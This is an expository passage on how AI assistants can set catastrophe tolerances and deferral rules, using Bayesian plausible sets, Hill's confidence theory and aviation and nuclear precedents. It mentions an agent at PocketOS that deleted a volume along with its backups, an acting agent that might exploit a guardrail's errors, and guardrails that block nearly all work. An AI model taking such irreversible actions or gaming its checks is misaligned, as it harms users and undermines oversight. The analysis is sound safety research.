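People who can't agree how bad a disaster would be may still agree on how unlikely it has to be. They can list the outcomes that count as catastrophes and set a *tolerable catastrophe probability*, the highest probability of such an outcome that they accept over a stated period. The only thing then needed from each hypothesis is the probability that an action ends in catastrophe. Dividing every loss under H3 by 1,000 therefore has no effect, as long as destroying a permanent record still counts as a catastrophe.

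A designer can derive a *mass cutoff* from the tolerable probability of catastrophe. The cutoff either limits the total posterior probability the system may ignore or sets the probability below which it may ignore a single hypothesis.

### One decision

Suppose a system ignores hypotheses with a total posterior of $e$, and each of the others gives the proposed action at most a probability $C$ of catastrophe. If the posterior is calibrated, so that hypotheses with a 3% posterior turn out to be true 3% of the time, then

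$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le e + C$$

The worst case is that catastrophe is certain under every ignored hypothesis.

In the shared-folder example, suppose the catastrophe is the destruction of a permanent record and the tolerance is 0.001. If the assistant ignored H3 and deleted the archive, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.03, which is 30 times the tolerance, so the assistant has to ask or leave the archive alone. It can rename the files without asking, because renaming destroys no record under any hypothesis. The expected-loss rule gives the same results, but this method doesn't need the figure of 1,000.

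But the tolerance covers only catastrophes, so ordinary losses need a separate rule. If renaming the files broke links and caused a loss of 500 under H3, the assistant would still go ahead unless the designer had counted broken links as a catastrophe.

The tolerance still applies after the assistant asks the user. If the user is wrong one time in 20, asking and following the answer leaves a probability of 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015 that the assistant destroys a record, which is still too high. One answer was enough under the expected-loss rule, but here the assistant would have to keep the archive or get a second, independent confirmation, which would bring the probability down to 0.000075.

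### Many decisions

Over a long run of decisions, the total risk depends on whether the system ignores the same hypotheses each time.

Suppose an assistant deletes 1,000 files from one folder, each time ignoring the same 0.1%-probability hypothesis that the whole folder is a record. Either the folder is a record or it isn't, so the chance that the assistant is ignoring a true hypothesis is 0.1% however many files it deletes.

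Now suppose the 1,000 deletions are in folders that belong to unrelated users, and each folder has its own 0.1% chance of being a record. The chance of destroying at least one record is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. To keep the total at 0.1%, the assistant could ignore a risk of at most about one in a million for each deletion.

The risk can grow even faster. Suppose exactly one of 100 archives is a record, each is equally likely to be it, and the assistant gets no feedback. Each deletion has an agreement mass of 99%, so the assistant ignores the 1% chance that the archive is the record. After 100 deletions, it has certainly destroyed the record. Christiano's example, in which a different hypothesis dissents at each decision, has the same structure.

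If the posterior doesn't change, the probability that the system ignores the true hypothesis at some point is the total probability of the hypotheses it ignores at least once. An agreement threshold applied to one decision at a time doesn't limit this total.

### Keeping the truth in the plausible set

The posterior usually does change, and misleading early evidence might push the true hypothesis below the cutoff. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the probability that this ever happens. It uses the same plausible set as the imitator described under "Agreement thresholds", which excludes a hypothesis if its posterior is less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all more probable ones.

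The proof follows the quantity $W$, which is 1 divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis. $W$ rises when the evidence is misleading. Let $w_j$ be the current posterior of hypothesis $j$ and $P_j(z)$ the probability it gives to the next observation $z$, with a star marking the true hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, the expected value of $W$ after the next observation is

$$\sum_z P_*(z)\,\frac{\sum_j w_j P_j(z)}{w_* P_*(z)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_*}\sum_j w_j \sum_z P_j(z) = \frac{1}{w_*}$$

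The true probabilities $P_*(z)$ cancel, and everything else sums to 1. The right-hand side is the current value of $W$, so $W$ is a supermartingale, meaning that on average it never rises.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, but a system thinks it equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90% of the time. $W$ starts at 2. If the coin lands heads, the posterior probability that it is fair falls to 36% and $W$ rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, the posterior rises to 83% and $W$ falls to 1.2. Because the coin is fair, these outcomes are equally likely, so the expected value of $W$ after the flip is still 2.

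By Ville's inequality, a non-negative process of this kind has probability at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare $W$ to a stock whose expected price never rises. If the price had more than a 1% chance of growing a hundredfold, someone could profit on average by buying the stock and selling it when that happened, which contradicts the assumption.

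The posterior of the truth therefore has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever falling below $\delta$ times its prior. Since the combined posterior of any group of hypotheses is at most 1, a hypothesis with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ is always in the plausible set. So if

$$\alpha < \delta \times P(\text{truth})$$

where $P(\text{truth})$ is the prior of the true hypothesis, the truth stays in the set throughout with a probability of at least $1-\delta$.

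This bound covers every step at once, so it doesn't need to be multiplied by the number of decisions. In the 100-archive example, each hypothesis has a prior of 1%. A designer who wants $\delta = 0.0005$ must set $\alpha$ below 0.000005. This keeps all 100 hypotheses in the set, so the assistant asks before deleting anything until it learns which archive is the record.

No general argument could give a much better bound. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the first observation has probability $\delta$ under the true hypothesis and is certain under its only rival, and both hypotheses give every later observation the same probability. If that first observation occurs, the posterior of the true hypothesis falls to about $\delta$ times its prior (when the prior is small) and stays there.

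### From a total tolerance to a cutoff

The system can now act alone only if every hypothesis in the plausible set gives the action a probability of catastrophe of at most $C$. While the truth is in the set, the real probability is also at most $C$. Over $T$ actions taken without asking, the total probability of catastrophe is therefore at most

$$\delta + TC$$

The $\delta$ covers the possibility that the truth drops out at some point, in which case the bound assumes the worst.

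Suppose those responsible accept a 0.001 probability of catastrophe over 10,000 actions.

1. The designer assigns half the tolerance to the risk of losing the truth, so $\delta = 5 \times 10^{-4}$.
2. The other half, divided among 10,000 actions, gives $C = 5 \times 10^{-8}$.
3. If the true hypothesis has a prior of one in a million, $\alpha$ must be below $5 \times 10^{-10}$.

Dividing the tolerance differently has little effect on $\alpha$. Assigning 90% of it to $\delta$ would raise the limit on $\alpha$ only to $9 \times 10^{-10}$ and lower $C$ to $10^{-8}$. The prior matters much more, because $\alpha$ has to shrink in proportion to it.

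For the shared folder, the designer can treat the current posterior as the prior. H3 is the least probable hypothesis at 3%, so any $\alpha$ below 0.000015 protects the true hypothesis, whichever it is. The assistant then renames the files and asks about the archive. H2 also stays in the plausible set, but it no longer causes needless questions about file names, because renaming destroys no record if H2 is true.

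With $\alpha$ just below $5 \times 10^{-10}$, however, a single hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion can stop an action. The note in the shared folder threatened disaster if anyone renamed a file, and the probability that the threat was true was about that low, so it could block the renaming. Results like this lead some philosophers to ignore tiny probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior eventually concentrates on the truth when each observation is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. After that, the system needs to check only the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. But the system can't tell when it has seen enough data, and the assumption rarely holds for an agent whose actions affect what it observes next.

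### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a reward. Each of the ten arms was described by ten random bits that the agent could see. An arm's average reward was the number of positions in which both its bits and a hidden ten-bit string had a 1. The agent started with 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, one for each possible hidden string, and learned from noisy rewards.

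If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The arms with the highest rewards were therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps.

At each step, a guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeded $C$. The researchers compared four ways of making this estimate, over 10,000 episodes each:

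- the highest estimate from any hypothesis in the plausible set
- the estimate from the single hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm probability
- the average over all hypotheses, weighted by the posterior
- the true probability, which a real system wouldn't know

With $\alpha$ close to zero, the plausible-set guardrail blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward, even when $C$ was fairly high. The single-hypothesis guardrail was about as cautious. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the plausible-set guardrail blocked little and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as the average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

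The experiment favored the average because the hidden string came from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the agent's posterior was calibrated. The plausible set is meant to help when the prior is a poor guide to the truth, which the experiment didn't test.

Even the guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions at $C = 0.1$. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if every action carried a risk of 0.1, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be about 93%. A limit for each action must therefore account for the number of actions.

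The theory gives little guidance on choosing $\alpha$ in this experiment. The truth has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and an $\alpha$ above about 0.001 gives no guarantee. With larger values of $\alpha$, the guardrail's estimates were at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theory promised. But for arms with a 50% chance of exploding, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall record came from the less dangerous arms, so a developer who checked only how often the estimates were high enough would have missed the underestimates for the more dangerous ones.

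The agent couldn't ask for help. If the guardrail blocked every arm, the episode ended, which is a form of refraining. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help limit overcaution. The agent would then ask the mentor in some cases where it would otherwise stop and lose reward.

### A prior that nobody knows

To set $\alpha$, the designer needs a lower limit on the prior of the true hypothesis without knowing which hypothesis is true. Cohen and colleagues, who proved the same bound for their imitator, say they have no general guidance on estimating it.

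The true policy's prior could be extremely small. Cohen and colleagues mention a class of all programs that compute a policy in linear time, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of program length. If the true policy takes 1,000 bits to write down, its prior is roughly $10^{-301}$. With $\delta = 5 \times 10^{-4}$, $\alpha$ would have to be below about $5 \times 10^{-305}$, and no practical method could estimate posteriors that small.

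A smaller prior on the truth also raises the bound on the number of questions the imitator asks. If $\alpha$ is a fixed fraction of that prior, the bound grows as the inverse fourth power of the prior, so a prior ten times smaller raises the bound 10,000-fold.

Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a period in which the system always asks, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If each answer eliminates half of the rival hypotheses by weight, 20 answers raise the true hypothesis's prior from one in a million to about 50%, and $\alpha$ can then be as high as 0.00025. In the worst case, each answer eliminates only one of a great many hypotheses, and 20 answers barely raise the prior. A designer could observe how quickly the answers eliminate hypotheses, though this wouldn't show whether the true one remains.

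### When the truth is missing

If the truth is not among the hypotheses, its prior is zero and no value of $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, say that it lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. The posterior swings back and forth forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in one hypothesis and then in the other.

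Suppose an action is catastrophic under the 30% hypothesis and safe under the other. However small $\alpha$ is, the hypothesis that would have prevented the action will sometimes drop out of the plausible set.

With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose overall predictions are closest to the truth. That may not help with catastrophes, because a hypothesis can predict ordinary events almost perfectly and still be wrong about one rare action. The agent at PocketOS could have had an excellent model of routine file operations without considering that deleting one volume would also delete the backups.

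A low cutoff does help with hypotheses that the data can't tell apart. Suppose that under one hypothesis the training signal shows when harm has occurred, and under another it shows only when someone has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so their relative probabilities don't change. With a small enough $\alpha$, both are very likely to stay in the plausible set. If the first hypothesis counts tampering with the records as harm, the system will then avoid it, even though it has never seen an example of tampering.

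Bengio and colleagues list several problems to solve before anyone could use such a guardrail. A neural network would probably have to estimate the posteriors, and the agent proposing actions might learn to exploit the network's errors. Finding the most alarming plausible hypothesis is also harder than estimating the posterior. They hope to replace complete theories of the world with partial ones, which would be easier to search and wouldn't require any single hypothesis to be right about everything.

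### Splitting a hypothesis

If a cutoff applies to each hypothesis separately, which ones it excludes depends on how finely the designer divides them. At $\alpha = 0.01$, H3, which has a posterior of 3%, stays in the plausible set. Suppose the designer splits it into four equally probable versions, in which the record is for an auditor, a court, an archive or a regulator. Each version has a posterior of 0.75%, which is less than 1% of the combined posterior of H1, H2 and itself (97.75%). All four drop out, and the assistant deletes the archive, although the probability of disaster is still 3%.

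This is consistent with the theorem, because splitting H3 lowers the prior of whichever version is true, so $\alpha$ has to fall too. If there were 1,000 versions, the limit on $\alpha$ would drop from 0.000015 to 0.000000015. The versions can even make identical predictions, because the proof allows duplicates and counts each separately. Merging duplicates would help, but the designer would still have to decide how different two hypotheses must be to count separately.

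One remedy is to limit the total posterior probability of the ignored hypotheses. If the assistant may ignore at most 0.1% in total, it can't drop even one of the four versions. If there were 1,000 versions, it could drop 33 of them, and the other 967 would still prevent the deletion. But the limit has to cover the whole run, since the assistant might otherwise ignore a different 0.1% each time.

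A system with a calibrated posterior could limit the average probability of catastrophe across all its hypotheses instead of using a cutoff, as one of the bandit guardrails did. This keeps the total risk over $T$ actions to at most $T$ times the limit. Splitting a hypothesis doesn't change the average. The table shows what each approach requires for a tolerance of 0.001 over 10,000 actions.

| Approach | Limits | What the designer has to trust | Does splitting matter? |
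| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible set with a harm limit | $\alpha$ below $5 \times 10^{-4}$ times the truth's prior; harm at most $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | A lower limit on the truth's prior | Yes |
| Cap on total ignored posterior, with a harm limit | At most $5 \times 10^{-8}$ ignored per action; harm at most $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | A calibrated posterior | No |
| Average probability of harm | At most $10^{-7}$ per action | A calibrated posterior | No |

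If the designer trusts the posterior, the average is the simplest choice, and a cap on the ignored posterior is useful mainly when there are too many hypotheses to check. The plausible set requires less trust in the posterior, because its guarantee holds whenever the true hypothesis has a high enough prior, even if that prior badly understates how likely the hypothesis was. But it makes the system more cautious, because the most alarming plausible hypothesis always determines the decision.

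### Tolerances in aviation

The derivations so far take the tolerance as given. Aviation regulators have published explicit tolerances for decades. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out how unlikely a failure in an aircraft's systems should be, depending on the failure's effects.

| Class of failure | Typical effects | Allowed probability per flight hour, on the order of |
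| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | $10^{-3}$ or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | $10^{-5}$ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | $10^{-7}$ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ or less |

The last figure dates from the certification of Concorde. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that about 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems. They concluded that all catastrophic system failures together should have a probability of no more than $10^{-7}$ per flight hour. Since analysing every hazard together was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them, allowing each $10^{-9}$.

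This is the same method as dividing a total tolerance among 10,000 actions. The regulators derived the total from the accident rate of the time, so they never had to say how bad a crash is. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes from which to derive a total.

The FAA also warns against relying on the number. It isn't a target for the accident rate, and meeting it isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, so the calculations normally concern combinations of failures. Manufacturers have to check that these failures are independent, because one fire or one design error could cause several at once. An AI developer who multiplies the error rates of a model and its overseer also assumes that their errors are independent, which would be false if the overseer relied on the model's summary.

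The FAA doesn't currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. Manufacturers may assume that the crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive. For an assistant that defers to a user, the matching questions are whether the user would understand the warning and have time to consider it.

### Tolerances in nuclear power

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set safety goals for nuclear plants relative to the risks people already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average nearby resident's existing risk of accidental death, and plant operation should add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of dying of cancer for people in the area (NRC, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, 2025).

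These goals are hard to apply to a reactor design, so the commission also uses simpler benchmarks. Severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the core damage benchmark would allow about one accident a century.

The commission struggled to define the event it was limiting. Its staff spent several years trying to define "large release", then proposed in 1993 to stop because they had found that, at a limit of one in a million per year, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent. Treating catastrophe as a yes-or-no event avoids the need for a scale of harm, but someone still has to decide which outcomes count, and changing that decision can affect the rule's strictness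 as much as changing the tolerance does.

The commission treats these figures as goals for judging its regulations as a whole. In 1990 it said that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. An earlier version of the goals left out sabotage because the commission had no basis for measuring that risk. Anyone setting a tolerance for AI systems would have the same difficulty with deliberate misuse.

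### Proposals for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI systems rarely state what probability of catastrophe they would tolerate. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers most often use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can perform certain dangerous tasks. Crossing such a threshold shows that a harm is possible but not how probable it is, so a designer can't derive a mass cutoff from it.

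*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies partly on whether they define the most risk they would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. OpenAI's framework scored 20% on this criterion. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That definition could serve as the yes-or-no event, but OpenAI didn't link its capability thresholds to a maximum probability of such harm.

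*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds no single method from other industries that would suit every case, and suggests using subjective probabilities where experts can't agree on how likely a harm is. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never agreed on how much risk from AI is tolerable, and that the idea of an arms race has let promoters of AI substitute weaker standards of their own. If so, a developer could calculate a cutoff from a probability it chose alone, but that would not establish who may accept the risk.

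In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown of one in ten million per year and argues that the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell put the factor at 10 to 50 million, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026).

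The size of the gap depends heavily on the period. The nuclear limit is annual, but some technology executives have estimated a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophic harm from AI without stating a period. If 25% covers the next 50 years, it amounts to about 0.6% a year, which is still more than 500,000 times the looser of Russell's two limits. If the executives' estimates are roughly right, the risk is far too high over any reasonable period.

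A tolerance also has to specify whose actions it covers. If 1,000 AI systems each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 63%, even though every developer had met a tolerance of 0.1%. Ziosi and colleagues identify how risk adds up across the industry as an open problem. Many companies compare a new model's risk with that of existing models, so each release can look acceptable while total risk keeps rising.

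### The price implied by a tolerance

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to have infinite weight in a standard risk assessment, which combines probability with severity. It recommends the British principle of reducing risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Setting a tolerable probability of catastrophe also avoids the infinite weight, but both approaches imply that some further reductions in risk aren't worth the sacrifices they would require.

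As with an agreement threshold, the price follows from the point at which the system starts to ask. If it asks whenever the probability of catastrophe exceeds $p$, asking causes a loss of $c$ and prevents the catastrophe, and acting has no other drawback, then the implied loss from a catastrophe is

$$L = \frac{c}{p}$$

Choosing a tolerable probability of catastrophe also puts a number on the harm, which the designer wanted to avoid measuring. With $c = 1$ and $p = 0.001$, a catastrophe is as bad as 1,000 questions, the same loss assigned to a destroyed record in the shared-folder example. If a question takes a minute, that is about 17 hours of the user's time. A limit of $10^{-7}$ per action makes a catastrophe as bad as ten million questions, or about 19 years.

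Under the formula, a fixed total tolerance also makes the record's implied value depend on the number of actions, even though the record doesn't become more important when the assistant has more work to do. A tolerance of 0.001 spread over 10,000 actions gives the limit of $10^{-7}$ and implies that the record is worth ten million questions. Spread over ten actions, the same tolerance gives a limit of $10^{-4}$ and implies that the record is worth 10,000 questions. A fixed total makes more sense for a disaster that could happen only once and would end everything else, because what matters then is the chance of getting through the whole period.

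Nuclear regulators have tried to state openly how much to spend on reducing risk. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed spending up to \$1 million to prevent a delayed death from cancer and up to \$5 million to prevent an early death, in addition to its limits on risk. In 1983 the commission adopted a trial guideline of \$1,000 per person-rem (a unit of collective radiation dose) avoided. The final 1986 policy left the guideline out, after the committee warned that such calculations could come to dominate decisions about safety.

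For the assistant, comparing the two numbers is a useful check. If the user thinks losing the record would be as bad as answering 1,000 questions, a limit of $10^{-7}$ makes the assistant ask about risks up to 10,000 times smaller than the smallest risk the user would want to hear about.

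## Letting the required agreement rise with the stakes

A fixed tolerance for catastrophe makes a system equally strict about every action that could cause a catastrophe, and leaves ordinary losses to a separate rule. The system could instead judge how important each decision is and require stronger agreement for more important ones. The expected-loss rule already does a version of this, because its required agreement of $1 - c/L$ rises with the loss $L$ from a mistake. But it treats the posterior as exact, so a 3% chance based on a thousand similar folders counts the same as a 3% chance based on almost no evidence.

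### Hill's theory of deferral

In Brian Hill's theory, the importance of a decision determines which beliefs a person may rely on. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) gives the example of an urn of black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Someone has seen 15 balls drawn, each put back before the next draw, and nine were black. A bet on the next ball wins \$15 if it is black and loses \$10 if it is white, so it is favourable if more than 40% of the balls are black. If exactly 40% were black, the chance of nine or more black draws would be about 9.5%, so the draws support the bet, but only weakly.

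Hill thinks a person could reasonably accept this bet and still be undecided about one that wins \$1.5 million or loses \$1 million, even if that person values every extra dollar equally. The second bet is favourable under exactly the same condition as the first.

Hill (2015), in *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, turns the idea into a rule for people who can defer at a price:

1. The person's beliefs form a series of sets, each inside the next. Every member of a set is a complete assignment of probabilities. The smallest set contains only the person's best guess. Fewer statements hold throughout the larger sets, but the person is more confident of those that do.
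2. A function called the cautiousness coefficient picks a set $\mathcal{D}(A)$ for each menu of options $A$, with larger sets for more important decisions.
3. The person takes an option if it is at least as good as every other under every assignment in that set.
4. If no option passes, the person compares the price of deferring with a "cost of deciding", which is higher for decisions that call for more confidence. If the cost of deciding is greater, the person defers. Otherwise, the person goes by the best guess.

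In terms of losses, the third step lets the person choose $a$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_p[L(a,h)] \le \mathbb{E}_p[L(a',h)] \quad \text{for all } a' \in A \text{ and all } p \in \mathcal{D}(A)$$

Hill's rule requires unanimity among probability assignments, not among hypotheses. H3 blocks the deletion of the archive under the unanimity rule for hypotheses, no matter how improbable H3 is. Under Hill's rule, H3 blocks the deletion only if at least one assignment in the set makes H3 probable enough to change which option is best.

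### Two sets for the shared folder

Suppose the assistant has the following sets, with H2 taking up the remaining probability.

| | Probability of H1 | Probability of H3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best guess | 90% | 3% |
| Small set | 85% to 95% | 2% to 4% |
| Large set | 60% to 99% | 0.1% to 16% |

Data could supply such ranges. If 30 out of 1,000 similar folders had turned out to be permanent records, a 95% confidence interval for the true proportion would run from about 2% to 4%. If 1 out of 33 had, it would run from about 0.1% to 16%.

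The designer uses the small set for renaming files and the large set for deleting an archive. The assistant defers by asking, so it compares only proceeding and refraining. Renaming is better than refraining whenever H1's probability is above 2/7, or about 29%. Every probability assignment in the small set puts H1 above 2/7, so the assistant renames the files.

Deleting the archive is better than keeping it only if H3's probability is below about 0.5%. The large set contains probability assignments above and below that figure, so neither option passes. If the designer has set the penalty for deciding at 3 and the penalty for asking is 1, the assistant asks.

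These verdicts match those of the expected-loss rule, but they depend on which sets of probabilities the assistant uses. With the small set, the assistant would keep the archive without asking, because keeping it is better at every probability from 2% to 4%.

### Deferring without expecting to learn

On the standard economic account, handing over a decision makes sense only if the other person has better information. Hill argues that people also defer because they are unsure. The burden of deciding could explain why investors pay fund managers whose results seem too poor to justify the fees, and why some people consult horoscopes before important choices.

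The accounts make different predictions about small decisions. Suppose someone would pay an expert to decide whether to take a bet with \$1 million at stake. If they would pay only because of the expert's information, they should also pay something, however little, to delegate a \$10 bet on the same event. In Hill's theory, they may be confident enough to decide on the \$10 bet themselves, however low the expert's fee.

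Hill also combines the two reasons by adding their values. When the person lacks enough confidence, the value of deferring is the value of the expert's information plus the cost of deciding. In Case 2, a perfect answer is worth 4.85, so if the cost of deciding is 3, the value of deferring is 7.85.

| Rule for deleting the archive | Asking costs 1 | Asking costs 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of information alone | Ask | Keep the archive |
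| Hill's theory, small set | Keep the archive | Keep the archive |
| Hill's theory, large set | Ask | Keep the archive |
| Combined model, large set | Ask | Ask |

In the combined model, a person with enough confidence decides without considering what the expert knows, so with the small set the assistant keeps the archive even when an answer worth 4.85 costs only 1. A designer could close this gap by always checking the value of information and adding the cost of deciding only when the assistant lacks confidence.

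Hill describes the cost of deciding as psychological, and can in principle infer it from what people pay to avoid a choice. The designer of an AI system would have to set this cost. One reasonable interpretation of it is what those responsible would pay to have a human make an important decision, even if the human knew no more than the system.

### Are the stakes counted twice?

A Bayesian can object that the expected loss of deleting the archive already accounts for the loss of 1,000, which is why the assistant needs 99.9% agreement rather than 50%. If the assistant also trusts fewer of its beliefs because the loss is large, it counts the same harm twice and will ask about risks too small to justify a question.

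On this view, the assistant should find the best probabilities it can and minimise expected loss. The philosopher John Broome took a similar position on climate policy in 2012. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) quotes his advice to "stick with expected value theory" even without firm probabilities.

Hill, in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, replies that a single probability doesn't show how well the evidence supports it. A doctor may think two patients each have a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All the tests support that figure for one patient, while the other's results conflict. A Bayesian has to recommend the same treatment for both, and Hill asks whether it would be unreasonable to be more cautious with the second. Climate scientists already report probability and confidence separately. In Hill's example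 from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, they put a key measure of warming at "likely" between 2.5°C and 4°C with high confidence, and at "very likely" below 5°C with only medium confidence.

The disagreement matters for the archive if H3 is less probable. If the assistant's best guess for H3 is 0.05%, the expected loss of deleting is 0.5, so the expected-loss rule lets the assistant delete without asking. That seems right if the estimate comes from many thousands of similar folders. But if the evidence is so thin that the true probability could be 2%, the expected loss could be 20. Under Hill's rule, the assistant must ask if the set runs up to 2% and the cost of deciding exceeds 1.

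A Bayesian can rightly reply that the best guess should never have been 0.05%. If there is even a 10% chance that the right figure is 2%, the average is at least 0.2%. The expected loss is then at least 2, so the assistant asks. Hill's theory therefore adds most when nobody can say how much weight each figure in the range deserves. This is common for current AI agents, whose stated confidence is often a poor guide to their errors.

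Hill's rule also avoids one form of double counting. A larger set makes the assistant less likely to find an option that passes, but it doesn't make H3 more probable or push the assistant towards keeping the archive. Hill discusses another version that picks the option with the best worst-case expectation over the set. A larger set does make that version's evaluation more pessimistic, so the double-counting objection has more force against it.

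The formal dispute is about whether the odds someone accepts may depend on the size of the bet. A classic argument for exact probabilities is that anyone without them can be led to accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Hill points out that the argument relies on the assumptions that a person would buy or sell a bet at the same price and that this price grows in proportion to the stakes. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains at least ten black ones. Someone might pay no more than \$100,000 for a bet that pays \$1 million on black, yet pay much more than 10 cents for one that pays \$1. Hill shows that people who follow the theory are also safe from Dutch books.

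### A large bet made of small ones

A rule that requires less confidence when less is at stake can go wrong over a series of choices. Accepting the \$15 bet 100,000 times on the same ball is the same as accepting the \$1.5 million bet once. Someone who judges each small bet separately could therefore take on a large bet that they were not confident enough to accept.

In one of Hill's examples, a person may be willing to borrow \$500 to buy a financial product and then another \$500 to buy a second, but prefer to defer if offered the whole \$1,000 choice at once. Hill's theory permits this pattern, and Hill regards the deferral as reasonable. The danger for an AI agent is that it may never face the combined choice. An assistant that deletes a folder one file at a time could treat every deletion as minor and use the small set meant for low stakes for each one.

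A designer can reduce this risk by measuring the stakes of the whole task. The agent then has to recognise which steps belong together, including steps it hasn't planned yet. Hill accepts that theories without exact probabilities face objections about sequences of choices, but argues that Bayesianism's difficulties with poor evidence are more serious.

### Measuring the stakes before the choice

To pick a set, the assistant needs to know the stakes before it decides which beliefs to trust. Hill lists five possible measures of the stakes in the 2016 paper and endorses none of them. The table applies them to the choice between proceeding and refraining.

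| What counts as the stakes | Case 1: renaming files | Case 2: deleting an archive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The worst possible loss | 5 | 1000 |
| The best possible outcome | No loss | No loss |
| The expected loss from bad outcomes (here, losses above 3) | 4.5 | 30 |
| The largest gap between the options under any hypothesis | 5 | 1000 |
| The gap between the options under the hypothesis with the worst outcome | 5 | 1000 |

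The best possible outcome doesn't distinguish the cases, though it suits choices in which people stand to win different amounts. The worst possible loss can make a decision seem important even when the choice makes no difference, for example if the record will be lost whatever the assistant does. The largest gap avoids this problem, much as regret does.

The expected loss from bad outcomes depends on a probability that the assistant may be unsure of. But measures of stakes that leave out probability are easy to manipulate. Under such a measure, for example, the Pascal's mugging note about renamed files would make renaming them the highest-stakes decision the assistant had ever faced.

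In the 2015 paper, Hill instead infers the stakes from people's choices. If a person would defer a decision, Hill imagines raising the price of deferring until the person would rather decide alone. The higher that price, the more important the decision. A designer could similarly ask users how much time they would spend to make different kinds of decision themselves. Their answers would be least useful for actions whose consequences they hadn't imagined.

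Some working systems label actions in advance. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent whose developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether to ask. The labels don't depend on what the agent believes an action will do, so they could have helped at PocketOS, where the agent guessed wrongly about what a deletion would affect.

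Hill's theory also suggests that experts should supply the sets of probabilities and policymakers should choose how much confidence a decision requires. Similarly, a developer could estimate how often folders like this one are permanent records, while the user or the user's employer decides how cautious to be. A plain agreement threshold of 95% mixes that estimate with the decision about caution.

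### Two tests joined by "or"

Designers can combine agreement and stakes more simply by using a separate test for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent escalate to a human if its probability of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit.

With a threshold of 85%, this rule gives sensible results in both cases, which no single agreement threshold does. The assistant renames the files, because renaming has 90% agreement and is easy to undo, but it asks before deleting the archive, because deletion is irreversible.

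But the test for irreversible actions ignores probability. The assistant would ask before deleting the archive even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that it was a record. It would also ask before every email it sent. Users who get many needless requests may start approving them without reading them, which would weaken the protection where it matters.

Lin and colleagues describe systems that use risk tiers to allow or block whole classes of irreversible operations. They suggest that a reliable tier may limit the worst harm when detailed confidence estimates are inaccurate. A designer could use tiers for the few actions that could be ruinous and expected loss for the rest.

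### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

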